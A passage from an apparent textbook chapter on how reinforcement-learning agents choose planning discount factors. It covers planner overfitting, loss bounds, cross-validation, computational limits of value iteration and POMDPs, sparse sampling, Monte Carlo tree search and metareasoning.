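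Both the clock and the commitment give the people who set the original weights control over everyone who comes later. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent mixes its inherited weights with fresh ones at every step. The parameter η is the share given to the inherited weights, so η = 1 keeps the original plan and η = 0 uses only fresh weights. He tried it on a version of the work and play example in which the agent gradually comes to prefer occasional play. At η = 1 the agent works forever after the first day, for a value of 3.200 by the first day's standards. At η = 0.95 it works for 23 days and then plays every tenth day, for a value of 3.163. At η = 0 the value falls to 2.635.

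The compromise only works if η is high enough. Suppose the hotel's agent scales its weights so that Alice's stays at 1, and follows whichever plan is best under its current weights. It renovates once Bob's weight drops below 0.4. At η = 0.9, Bob's weight falls to 0.55 after one year and 0.35 after two, so the agent still renovates after two years. At η = 0.7, Bob's weight never falls below 0.46, so the agent never renovates.

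## Setting the planning horizon when the model is imperfect

An agent meant to value later rewards highly may do better by planning with a lower discount factor than the one its designer chose for its objective. Most agents estimate their model from data, and errors in the model can do more harm the further ahead the agent plans. With a perfect model and unlimited computing time, the agent should plan with the discount factor in its objective.

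### How a long horizon can mislead

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit per step in its present job. Its evaluation discount factor is 0.99, so staying is worth 100. It can instead search for a better job, earning nothing while it searches but having some chance at each step of finding a job that earns 1.5 units per step forever. Searching is worthwhile if that chance is above about 2%. The true chance is 0.5%, which makes searching worth only about 50.

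The agent has to estimate this chance from 20 recorded attempts. The probability that at least one of them succeeded is almost 10%. A single success gives an estimate of 5%. With a discount factor of 0.99, searching then seems to be worth 125, so the agent searches and loses about 50 units. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same estimate makes searching seem worth 4.7 and staying worth 10, so the agent stays.

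The danger grows with the number of options. If there are ten equally poor ways to search, each with 20 recorded attempts, the probability that at least one looks promising is 63%. The planner picks whichever looks best, so it tends to pick the one with the luckiest record. Statisticians call this overfitting, fitting accidents of the data instead of the process that produced the data.

A short horizon can also lead to worse choices. If the true chance is 5%, searching is worth 125, and an agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 gives up 25 units by staying.

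### Why a higher factor admits more policies

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a short horizon by counting policies. With the states, actions and rewards fixed, they count every policy that would be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. These are the policies a planner might choose after seeing the data.

They prove that this collection never shrinks as γ rises. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so the collection contains a single policy, provided no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward. S states and A actions give A^S policies, and at least A^(S−2) of them can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1, unless the best available reward is the same in every state. For 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be optimal.

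The proof that the collection never shrinks uses a slower version of the environment. If a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 in some environment, we can change that environment so that, at each step, the agent stays where it is with probability 10/11 and otherwise moves as before. Everything then happens eleven times more slowly on average, and planning at 0.99 ranks policies exactly as planning at 0.9 did in the original. Any policy that can be optimal at 0.9 can therefore also be optimal at 0.99.

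### A bound on the planning loss

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss defined earlier is no more than

(γ_eval − γ)R / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/δ) / (2n))

Here γ_eval is the evaluation discount factor, γ is the planning discount factor, R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of policies in the collection, and n is the number of samples for each state-action pair. The result assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent knows the rewards and estimates only the transitions.

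The first term bounds the loss from planning too short-sightedly with a perfect model, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second term bounds the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with γ. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a wrong transition estimate can make the agent misjudge a future worth up to R/(1 − γ). The other appears because the agent can repeat the error at every step of its horizon. The logarithm contains N because the estimate has to be accurate for every candidate policy at once.

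If R is 1 and H is the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), the bound simplifies to H_eval − H + cH², where H_eval is 1/(1 − γ_eval) and c is twice the square-root term. For fixed c, the bound is lowest at H = 1/(2c). Since c is proportional to 1/√n, quadrupling the data doubles the recommended horizon, up to H_eval.

The table shows this calculation for 10 states, 2 actions, an evaluation factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.05, with N at its maximum of 1,024. No policy can lose more than 100 units in this problem, so a bound above 100 adds no information.

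| Samples per state and action | Planning factor with the lowest bound | Lowest bound | Bound when planning at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100.2 | 11,669 |
| 10,000 | 0.896 | 95.2 | 522 |
| 100,000 | 0.967 | 84.9 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.990 | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.99 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

Even with a million samples for each of the 20 pairs, or 20 million observations of a tiny problem, the bound still allows the agent to lose half the reward it could have earned. The direction of the advice is sound, but the bound is far too loose to use for choosing a planning factor.

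The policy count also has less effect than the theory suggests. Reducing N from 1,024 to 1 lowers the model-error part by only about 30%, because N is inside a logarithm under a square root. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces that part a hundredfold through (1 − γ)² alone. The bound therefore supports the claim that errors accumulate over a long horizon more strongly than the claim that the number of policies explains overfitting.

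Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) plotted the bound for similar problems in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and reported that it favours γ = 0 whenever there are fewer than 50,000 samples. This doesn't match the bound's formula, which is lowest near γ = 0.95 at 50,000 samples. They are right that actual planning loss shows the benefit of an intermediate discount factor much more reliably than the bound does.

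### What happened in random problems

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to any of 5 next states, with random probabilities, and average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. The evaluation discount factor was 0.99. For each MDP, they generated 1,000 datasets of each of four sizes, containing 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of 10 random actions. The datasets therefore had an average of 2.5 to 25 observations per state-action pair, depending on their size.

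The planner estimated rewards and transitions from each dataset, then solved the estimated model exactly with 11 planning factors from 0 to 0.99. Jiang and colleagues evaluated each resulting policy in the true MDP with a discount factor of 0.99. As the planning factor rose, planning loss first fell and then increased. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every MDP. Even with 50 runs, the average best factor was only about 0.65, a horizon of under three steps.

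A related test with known rewards showed the overfitting directly. As the planning discount factor rose, the chosen policies kept scoring better in the estimated model, but beyond some point they did worse in the true model. Arumugam and colleagues later reproduced the U-shape in the same kind of random MDP.

These problems suit short horizons unusually well. Every state offers some reward, and random transitions soon erase the effect of the starting state, so an agent loses little by ignoring the distant future. In the opening example, a planner with a factor of 0.65 would always take 10 units now over option B, whose rewards begin at step 11. The experiments show that the best planning factor can be well below the evaluation factor, but their specific values shouldn't be copied into other problems.

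Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model was accurate but too large to solve. They used RockSample, a standard test in which a simulated rover must decide which rocks to examine and collect, and planned by sampling possible futures at each step. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples, an intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. Searching deeper takes more computation, and it also spreads the same samples over more possible futures, which makes each estimate less reliable and can make the plan worse.

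### Hidden states and outside events

Some errors remain however much data an agent has, because it may be unable to observe everything that matters. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, generated 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states, then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 of them. For each version, they looked for the discount factor above which the best policy stops changing. This threshold tended to be lower when the agent could distinguish fewer states. Raising the discount factor above it brings no benefit and exposes the agent to more model error.

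If only one observation is possible, the calculation implies that the agent can plan at γ = 0 without loss. But it assumes that all the states behind an observation are equally likely, whatever the agent has done. A saver who can't see the account balance still gets richer by saving every month, and the calculation ignores this kind of effect. It may exaggerate how short-sighted a poorly informed agent should be.

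Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. They trained 10 agents for each combination and tested each one on 100 different starting conditions. With accurate sensors, agents with the highest factor earned the most reward. With moderate noise, agents with a lower factor could do better, so a shorter horizon can reduce the harm from missing information. With heavy noise, too much information was missing for any agent to learn the task, whatever its discount factor.

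Model errors can also be concentrated in one part of a problem. For example, a hospital can predict how moving a patient will affect its free beds more accurately than it can predict how many patients will arrive during an epidemic. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, study problems like this, using "inputs" to mean outside events that the agent can observe but not influence. In their bound, the loss from model error depends on how badly the agent predicts the inputs, multiplied by how much the inputs affect rewards and the results of actions. Inaccurate weather forecasts, for instance, don't justify a short horizon if the weather doesn't affect the agent's work.

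Another experiment tested this with a different version of the cart. The agent received a reward of 0.5 units per step in a safe central zone, 1.25 in a high-reward zone to one side, and −0.25 elsewhere. In some runs the high-reward zone never moved. In others it had a 90% chance of switching sides at every step, though in the agent's model it was fixed. Planning far ahead worked best when the model was correct about this, but sometimes led to catastrophic results when it was wrong.

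With the moving zone, an agent that waits on one side earns 1.25 about half the time and loses 0.25 the other half. That averages 0.5, the same as in the safe zone, so the trip gains nothing and risks dropping the pole. A planner with a correct model could work this out at any horizon. A low planning factor helped only because it stopped the agent from acting on the false assumption, and correcting that assumption would be a better fix.

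Using one planning factor for the whole problem is therefore crude. Lefebvre and Durand suggest letting it vary with the current input. They prove that inputs with similar long-term effects have similar best factors if planning loss has a single, sufficiently curved minimum, which a designer would have to check.

### Letting the horizon grow with experience

An agent that meets a series of related tasks can use earlier ones to improve its model of the next, and then plan further ahead. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 15 random MDPs whose transition probabilities differed only slightly. In each task, the agent received 5 samples per state and action. It combined them with the average of its earlier models, and gave that average more weight when the tasks seemed more alike. The best planning factor rose from below 0.5 at the start to above 0.7 by the end,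 with an evaluation factor of 0.99.

When the tasks had little in common, the best discount factor stayed around 0.5. The number of tasks an agent has completed is therefore a poor guide to how far it should plan, which depends on how much it can learn from those tasks about the present one.

Khetarpal and colleagues also tried two rules for raising the planning factor automatically. One makes the horizon grow as the fifth root of the effective amount of data, so doubling it takes 32 times as much data. The other minimises a simplified version of their loss bound, which gives

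γ = (1 − C)/(1 + C)

where C falls as the agent gathers data and completes more tasks. They then add a constant, typically between 0.25 and 0.5, because the bound alone is too cautious at the start. (Their printed rule jumps to γ = 1 when C falls below 1/2, but the expression they minimise is still lowest at the value above.)

Both rules beat planning with a factor of 0.99 throughout. The second also beat the best single factor chosen in hindsight. This supports raising the planning factor gradually, though the added constant came from inspecting results on the same kind of problem. In a new setting, a designer would have to find it by testing.

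The best horizon doesn't always grow steadily with data. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) studied agents that infer a reward function from an expert's actions in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used four kinds of simulated grid task, with 10 environments of each kind and a true discount factor of 0.99. They scored each learned policy by counting the states in which it chose a different action from the expert.

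The best discount factor was below 0.99 at every amount of data. It began high, fell sharply as demonstrations were added, and then gradually rose. Xu and colleagues explain that with very few demonstrations, the agent needs a long horizon to work out what the expert would do in states it has never seen, while with somewhat more, avoiding overfitting matters more. A factor chosen this way helps the agent copy the expert, and it shouldn't be read as a measure of the expert's patience.

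### Other ways to prevent overfitting

Lowering γ reduces the weight of every distant consequence, including those the model predicts well. Arumugam and colleagues tried two alternatives that leave γ unchanged. In one, the planner assumes that at each step it will take a random action with probability ε. This discourages plans that depend on a precise sequence of doubtful events. In random MDPs, an intermediate ε worked best, and the best value fell as the amount of data grew.

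Assuming random actions may work much like lowering γ. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the limit that Arumugam and colleagues give on the loss from assuming random actions in a perfect model is 91.7 units. Lowering γ to 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 instead gives a limit of 90.8. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that the method may work by shortening the effective horizon, because random actions make later states less predictable.

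The other alternative is a simpler policy. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land gently on a target. Arumugam and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 recorded episodes, then used it to train neural-network policies with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units (the adjustable elements between a network's input and output). Larger networks kept scoring better in the learned model, but in the real simulator performance declined beyond about 250 units. Using a smaller network limits how closely the policy can fit the model's errors and keeps the full weight on later rewards, but the network may be unable to represent a good but complicated plan.

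A designer can also correct the model where it is weakest. Lefebvre and Durand describe work by Rathnam and colleagues (2024) that keeps one horizon for the whole problem and adjusts the transition estimates more strongly where they are less certain. In the job-search example, the designer could combine the 20 attempts with a prior estimate of how often such searches succeed. Better evidence would then change the agent's plan without a new discount factor.

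### Choosing the planning factor by testing

Since the bounds are too loose, a designer has to find the planning factor by experiment. Jiang and colleagues did this with cross-validation. They divided the recorded transitions into three parts, built a planning model from two of them and a test model from the third, and rotated the parts. Across 10,000 random MDPs, no fixed planning factor was best at every amount of data, but cross-validation came close to the best fixed factor at each amount. Xu and colleagues had similar success with a single split, using 80% of the demonstrations for training and 20% for testing.

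In practice, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the evaluation factor before testing, and do not change it in response to the results.
2. Compute a policy for each of several planning factors. It is better to space them by horizon than by γ. Horizons of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps correspond to factors of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99.
3. Score every policy with the evaluation factor, on held-out data or in a trusted simulator, and choose the planning factor that scores best.
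4. Repeat the test when the agent has substantially more data, and lengthen the horizon if the results support it.

Scoring each policy with its own planning factor would hide the later losses that a short horizon causes. The simulator also needs to be independent of the planning model. If both contain the same false assumption about where the pay zone will be, the policy that exploits that assumption will get the highest score.

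When several discount factors score about equally well, Jiang and colleagues suggest using the lowest to save computation. If delayed harm is possible, the highest is safer, because tests usually miss more of the distant future than the near future. The designer should record the chosen value as a temporary planning setting. If someone later copies it into the agent's objective, the agent will keep neglecting distant rewards even after its model has improved.

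### Where the test can fail

Small test sets can make short-sighted policies look better than they are. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model built from few observations omits many possible outcomes, so it contains less randomness than the real environment. Repeating the split and checking how much the scores vary helps reveal this bias but doesn't remove it.

Held-out episodes may also end before harm appears. Suppose skipping maintenance on a machine gains 1 unit per step for 50 steps and then loses 5 units per step forever. At an evaluation factor of 0.99, a 50-step test shows a gain of 39.5 units, but the full effect is a loss of 263 units. A test would need 229 steps to cover 90% of the total discount weight.

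Short episodes can still be enough if the state records the machine's wear. With that record, a model can link an episode where wear builds up with another that starts with a worn machine. Episodes in the random MDPs could be linked this way, which is why runs of only 10 steps were useful there. If the state leaves out wear, the model can't link the episodes, and adding more short ones won't help.

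Rare catastrophes are harder to detect. If a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per episode of losing 50,000 units, it loses 50 units per episode on average. But 500 held-out episodes have a 61% chance of containing no such loss, in which case the policy will appear safe. Lowering the planning factor can also make the agent ignore a catastrophe that its model includes. A disaster 50 steps away has 61% of the weight of an immediate one at γ = 0.99, but only 0.5% at γ = 0.9. The designer should estimate such risks separately, from engineering knowledge or deliberate stress tests, and impose safety limits that do not depend on the planning factor.

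The test can also lead to too short a horizon when rewards are rare and late. Suppose an agent can take 1 unit now or follow a difficult route to 100 units at step 50. The distant reward is worth 60.5 units now at γ = 0.99 and 0.5 at γ = 0.9. If no held-out episode reaches it, a test model built from those episodes scores the long route at zero, and the short-sighted policy scores higher. The solution is to collect episodes that reach the reward before comparing planning factors, for instance by starting some near the end of the route.

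## Planning within a computing budget

An agent with a perfect model has no statistical reason to shorten its planning horizon, but it can still run out of time before looking far enough ahead. Some planning methods slow down sharply with each step added to the horizon, and others with each detail added to the description of the world. Most practical planners save work by estimating part of the future instead of calculating it.

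### The price of looking further ahead

At γ = 0.9, an agent must look 44 steps ahead to leave at most 1% of the total discount weight beyond its planning horizon, compared with the 459 steps found earlier for γ = 0.99. With two actions available at each step, there are 2^44 possible sequences, or about 1.8 × 10^13. A computer that checks a billion sequences per second would need almost five hours to choose one action. If each action can randomly lead to any of three states, the number of paths to check rises to about 1.7 × 10^34.

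Value iteration avoids this explosion by storing one value for each state, no matter how many paths lead to it. The table compares the two methods for a problem with 400 states and two actions.

| γ | Steps needed to leave 1% | Action sequences to search | Value-iteration updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 35,200 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 72,000 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 1.5 × 10^138 | 367,200 |

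The office robot's world has 400 states, which combine five locations, five levels of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. Boutilier and colleagues warn that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. If the designer adds 30 more yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 30 doors is open, there are over 400 billion states, and value iteration has to update all of them in every sweep. A planner with limited computation therefore can't list every state of a detailed world or every path over a long horizon.

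### What discounting makes easier

Discounting helps value iteration because an error in tomorrow's value affects today's value with a weight of only γ. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and at γ = 0.9 an error of 100 units falls below 1 within 44 sweeps. Without discounting, γ is 1, so this bound doesn't guarantee that errors shrink.

Finding the best policy can take much longer than finding a good one. In the earlier choice at γ = 0.95 between 10 units now and a later stream worth 11.376, a planner that ignores rewards beyond its horizon must look 52 steps ahead to choose the stream. If the immediate reward were 11.37, it would have to look 158 steps ahead, although the wrong choice would lose less than 0.01 units. The closer the two values are, the longer value iteration takes to determine which is larger, even if the number of states stays the same.

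An agent that accepts a nearly optimal policy avoids this problem. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) shows that value iteration is then strongly polynomial, which means that the amount of arithmetic it needs grows no faster than some polynomial in how many states and actions there are, regardless of how many digits the rewards have.

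Policy iteration can find an exactly optimal policy with the same kind of guarantee. It starts from any policy and calculates its value function. It then switches each state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats the process until nothing changes. Ye (2011), in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial*, proved that the method is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, tightened Ye's limit on the number of rounds, so that it grows in proportion to

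(m/(1−γ)) × log(n/(1−γ))

where n is the number of states and m is the number of state-action pairs. With 400 states, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this limit about 13 times larger.

The guarantee for policy iteration depends on the fixed discount factor as well as the method. Zhong and Ye (2026) show this in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, where they construct problems without randomness in which policy iteration steps through its policies like a binary counter. With 2,369 states and at most two actions in each, their construction forces more than a million rounds. It requires a γ so close to 1 that the effective horizon exceeds 10^1426 steps, so the result isn't a practical reason to avoid policy iteration.

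Dantzig's rule, a version of the method that changes the action in only one state per round, doesn't have this weakness. It picks the state where the change brings the largest gain, then recalculates all the values. Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, proved that this rule needs only polynomially many rounds in problems without randomness, whatever the discount factor.

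### When the agent can't see the state

These guarantees assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it receives only observations and has to track the probability of each state, and this set of probabilities is called a belief. Even with two states there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the agent can't store a value for each one.

In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved that no algorithm can always determine whether an infinite-horizon POMDP has a policy that reaches a given value. This holds with or without discounting, but their results ruling out approximation apply only to undiscounted objectives.

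Discounting makes approximation possible because it limits how much the distant future can matter. To estimate the best achievable value to within 1% of the maximum possible, a planner can look far enough ahead that later rewards could add less than 1% of that maximum, then solve the resulting finite problem. If the exact value is 50, however, the planner may still be unable to tell whether it is above, below or equal to 50, because every approximation leaves a small margin of error on both sides.

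Without discounting, a planner has no such stopping point. Suppose an agent wants to maximise its chance of ever reaching a target. Searching more steps can only raise its estimate of that chance, but the agent can't tell how much more an even longer search would raise it. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that no algorithm can always distinguish a problem where the best chance exceeds 2/3 from one where it is below 1/3. If the agent could see the state, it could calculate the best chance in polynomial time.

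Fijalkow and colleagues found a large class of exceptions in which an agent that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and observation, so the set of states it considers possible never grows. The class includes a standard test problem in which an agent listens for a tiger before choosing which of two doors to open. For these problems, an algorithm can approximate the chance of success to any desired accuracy, although the proven upper bound on its running time is triply exponential.

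A value that can be approximated in principle can still take a lot of computation to approximate. Even over a finite horizon, deciding whether a POMDP has a policy that earns a given total reward is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The problem remains hard when the agent is restricted to policies that never change over time. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that efficiently approximating the best value of such a policy would require P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This result also holds with discounting.

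Hutter's idealised agent AIXI is harder still to compute, because it doesn't know which computable environment it is in. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that AIXI isn't even limit computable, meaning that no program that keeps revising its answer is guaranteed to eventually settle on the right one. When two actions have the same value, the program may never settle, because improved estimates can keep changing which action looks better. They also showed that a version that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best is limit computable. But the agent can't tell when its answer has settled, so it would still need some other way to decide when to stop calculating and act.

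### Sampling a few futures

An agent that can simulate its world doesn't have to list every state or every outcome. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, assume only that it has a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. Their algorithm plans for the agent's present state:

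1. Try each available action C times in the simulator, and record the reward and the next state each time.
2. Do the same from each of those next states, and continue until the tree is H steps deep.
3. Give every state at the bottom of the tree a value of zero.
4. Work back up the tree. The estimate for an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of its C sampled next states, and the value of a state is the highest estimate among its actions.
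5. Take the action with the highest estimate at the top, then plan again from the state that follows.

Suppose C is 3 and γ is 0.9. Repairing a machine gives a reward of 0 now and leads to sampled states worth 4, 5 and 6, so its estimate is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Running the machine without a repair gives a reward of 1 now and leads to sampled states worth 2, 3 and 4, so its estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. Repairing has the higher estimate, so the agent repairs the machine.

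The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states, because the algorithm has to estimate only the average value of the next state, not the probability of each one. Similarly, a pollster can estimate average income from a sample whose size doesn't depend on the country's population.

The number of simulator calls grows exponentially with the horizon: with k actions, C samples per action and H steps, the tree takes about (kC)^H calls. At k = 2 and C = 3, this is 7,776 calls for 5 steps and 60 million for 10. With γ = 0.9, two actions and rewards of at most 1, no policy is worth more than 10 units. To guarantee a policy within 1 unit of the best, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues require 79 steps and about 55 billion samples per action, or roughly 10^872 calls. Their theorem proves that the number of calls can be independent of the number of states, but nobody could run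 the algorithm with those settings.

An agent can reduce the computation by taking fewer samples further down the tree, where discounting makes errors matter less. If the number at depth i is γ^(2i) × C, the running time falls to about the square root of what it was, though in this example that still leaves 10^436 calls. The agent can also merge copies of the same state at the same depth. If only 1,000 states are reachable, no level of the tree needs more than 1,000 entries.

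Kearns and colleagues prove that any planner whose only source of information is a simulator needs computation exponential in the planning horizon H on some problems. Their example is a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf and no reward elsewhere. A failed attempt reveals nothing about which of the remaining leaves has the reward, so the planner has to try a large share of the 2^H leaves. To do better, it needs some hint about which states are promising before it reaches the reward.

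### Estimating what lies beyond the search

An estimate of the value of each state at the edge of the search can provide such a hint. In the earlier choice at γ = 0.95, a planner that looks only 10 steps ahead reaches none of the later stream's payments, but it will still choose the stream if it estimates that the stream will be worth 18 units when it starts. The true value is 20, so even an estimate that is 10% too low reduces the search needed from 52 steps to 10.

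Dimitri Bertsekas, whose textbooks on dynamic programming cover this kind of planning, gives a bound on the loss. If the planner looks H steps ahead with a correct model, and no edge estimate is wrong by more than ε, the resulting policy loses at most

2γ^H ε/(1−γ)

compared with the best policy. An edge error reaches the present decision with weight γ^H. The factor of 2 allows for an estimate that is too high for a bad option and too low for a good one, and the division by 1−γ allows for the agent making such a mistake at every step.

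At γ = 0.99, extending the search from 10 steps to 100 reduces γ^H only from 0.90 to 0.37. Cutting the error of the value estimates at the edge of the search by 60% would lower the bound by about as much. With two actions and exhaustive search, the 90 extra steps would multiply the number of action sequences by about 10^27. Better estimates can therefore be far more useful than extra depth when γ is close to 1.

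The bound is more useful for comparing these two improvements than for predicting the actual loss. If rewards are at most 1 and edge estimates can be wrong by 1 unit, it allows a loss of 181 units at a depth of 10, although no policy can be worth more than 100. It also counts errors that don't change the agent's choice. For example, if every edge estimate is 5 units too high, all the options gain the same amount.

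The edge estimates must use the evaluation discount factor. If a designer trains them with γ = 0.9, they value the stream in the example at 10 units at its start instead of 20. The planner then values the stream at 5.7 now and chooses the 10-unit reward instead, however carefully it searches the first 10 steps. The designer may have lowered γ in training only to make learning easier, but the planner will still use the estimates as the full value of later rewards.

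### Searching selectively

Sparse sampling uses as much computation on hopeless actions as on promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one simulated path at a time. Each path starts at the present state and follows the actions that currently seem most worth trying until it leaves the existing tree. The search then adds a new state to the tree, estimates its value with a quick simulation or a learned value function, and updates the average value of each action along the path.

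In its most common form, the search chooses the action with the highest value of

average return + c√(ln N/n)

where N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose it has visited a state 100 times with c = 1. One action has averaged 0.6 over 80 tries and another has averaged 0.5 over 20. Their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the search tries the less familiar action next. If that action keeps disappointing, its score falls and the search returns to the other one.

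Using average returns to guide a search works when early results help predict later ones. In the binary tree of Kearns and colleagues, every try before the successful one returns zero, so the averages are all zero and can't guide the search.

An agent can also plan further ahead by using larger units. The office robot could choose between routines such as "fetch the mail" and "tidy the laboratory" instead of considering each turn and movement separately. If each routine takes 20 steps, a 459-step plan contains only 23 choices. With two routines to choose from, the robot has about 8.4 million plans to check, compared with 10^138 sequences of single steps.

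Planning with routines introduces its own errors. The planner can't find a plan that requires stopping halfway through a routine unless the designer allows interruptions. Discounting must also depend on elapsed time rather than the number of routines. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after a 20-step routine should have a weight of 0.82. A planner that multiplies by 0.99 once per routine would treat that reward as if it were one step away, and would be far too patient.

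The agent can also vary how far ahead it plans. In *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019) trained several value functions for the same agent and used disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. When the functions disagreed by more than a set amount, the agent planned to its full horizon. Otherwise, it shortened the horizon where the learned values agreed well with its planned returns. It also tended to stop planning when another round of planning improved its plan by less than a set percentage.

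The experiments used simulated robots that had to keep acting without resets while their bodies or tasks changed. The agents had an accurate simulator of the present world but no information about future changes. On a hopping robot whose target speed changed without notice, two versions of the adaptive method earned average rewards of 0.48 and 0.45. A standard receding-horizon planner that used eight rounds of calculation per step averaged −0.30, and a learned policy without planning averaged −2.42. POLO, another planner with learned value estimates, did slightly better than the adaptive method, at 0.57, so the main benefit of adapting was that it saved computation.

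More planning didn't always help. On a simulated humanoid in an unchanging world, the standard planner earned a reward of 1.87 with three rounds of calculation per step and 1.88 with eight, both slightly better than the adaptive method's result. The reward for the hopping robot, also in an unchanging world, rose more, from 0.19 to 0.36, though results for that robot varied a lot between runs. An agent that does the same amount of planning in every situation will waste computation in some and plan too little in others.

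### When to stop thinking

Metareasoning is deciding what to compute next and when to stop and act. The statistician I. J. Good argued that a rational agent should maximise expected value after allowing for the time and other resources its thinking uses, which he called type II rationality. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a method for programs. They treated each computation as an action and weighed how much it was expected to improve the agent's eventual choice against the time it would take.

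Suppose a delivery agent rates a familiar route at 10 and a new one at 9. Studying the map further will raise the new route's rating to 12 with probability 0.2, and otherwise lower it to 8.25. The new route's expected rating is still 9, but the agent can choose that route if its rating rises and keep to the familiar one if it falls, for an expected value of 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.4. This is 0.4 more than the agent would get by choosing now, so it should study the map only if the computation required is worth less than 0.4.

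A search has no value if it can't change the agent's decision, however much the agent learns from it. For example, if studying the map could only change the new route's rating to 8.5 or 9.5, and the familiar route is rated higher than both, the agent would take the familiar route either way.

Thinking delays the reward, which lowers its discounted value even if computing is free. If the search in the example postpones the delivery, it is worth at most three steps of delay at γ = 0.99, since 10.4 × 0.99^3 is 10.09 and a fourth step reduces this to 9.99. At γ = 0.9, even one step of delay is too much. An impatient agent therefore has reason to think less as well as prefer earlier rewards, and faster computing helps it by shortening the delay.

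When an agent doesn't know how long it will have to think, it can search to a depth of one step, then two, then three, and act on the latest result when time runs out. Each search repeats the work of the shallower ones, but in a tree with two branches per step, all the earlier searches together take slightly less computation than the deepest one. Kearns and colleagues suggest a similar approach for sparse sampling, in which the agent increases both the depth and the number of samples as time allows.

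### Computations that pay off only together

Judging each computation separately can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose the delivery agent can check the traffic on the new route, which will change the route's rating from 9 to either 9.9 or 8.1 with equal probability. Neither result would make the agent switch from the familiar route, so the check seems worthless on its own. But if the rating rises to 9.9, the agent can also run a detailed simulation, which will change the rating to either 12.8 or 7 with equal probability.

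If the traffic check goes well, the simulation raises the expected value from 10 to 0.5 × 12.8 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.4, a gain of 1.4. The check goes well half the time, so if the agent plans to run the simulation after a good check, its expected gain is 0.7 before subtracting for computation. If each computation reduces the payoff by 0.2, the expected reduction is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, because the agent always runs the check but runs the simulation only half the time. The plan's expected net gain is 0.4, but an agent that evaluates the traffic check by itself won't run it.

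This weakness is especially serious for long-term benefits. A search that needs 40 steps to find a reward may look useless for the first 39. Considering whole sequences of computations would avoid the mistake, but the number of sequences grows exponentially, as it does for sequences of actions. A designer can instead group computations that usually belong together, such as a traffic check and the simulation that follows a good result, and let the agent evaluate each group as a unit.

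### Choosing a program instead of each thought

Metareasoning also takes time. An agent that uses time worth 0.5 units to work out that a search is worth 0.4 would have done better to act at once. It could first work out whether the search is worth evaluating, but that takes time too, and if every computation needed another to justify it, the agent would never begin.

Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid this regress in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by defining optimality for whole programs. They call an agent bounded optimal if its program achieves the highest expected value of all the programs that can run on its machine, in the environments it will face. The designer compares programs by their performance, which already reflects the time they spend computing, so the program doesn't have to justify each computation as it runs.

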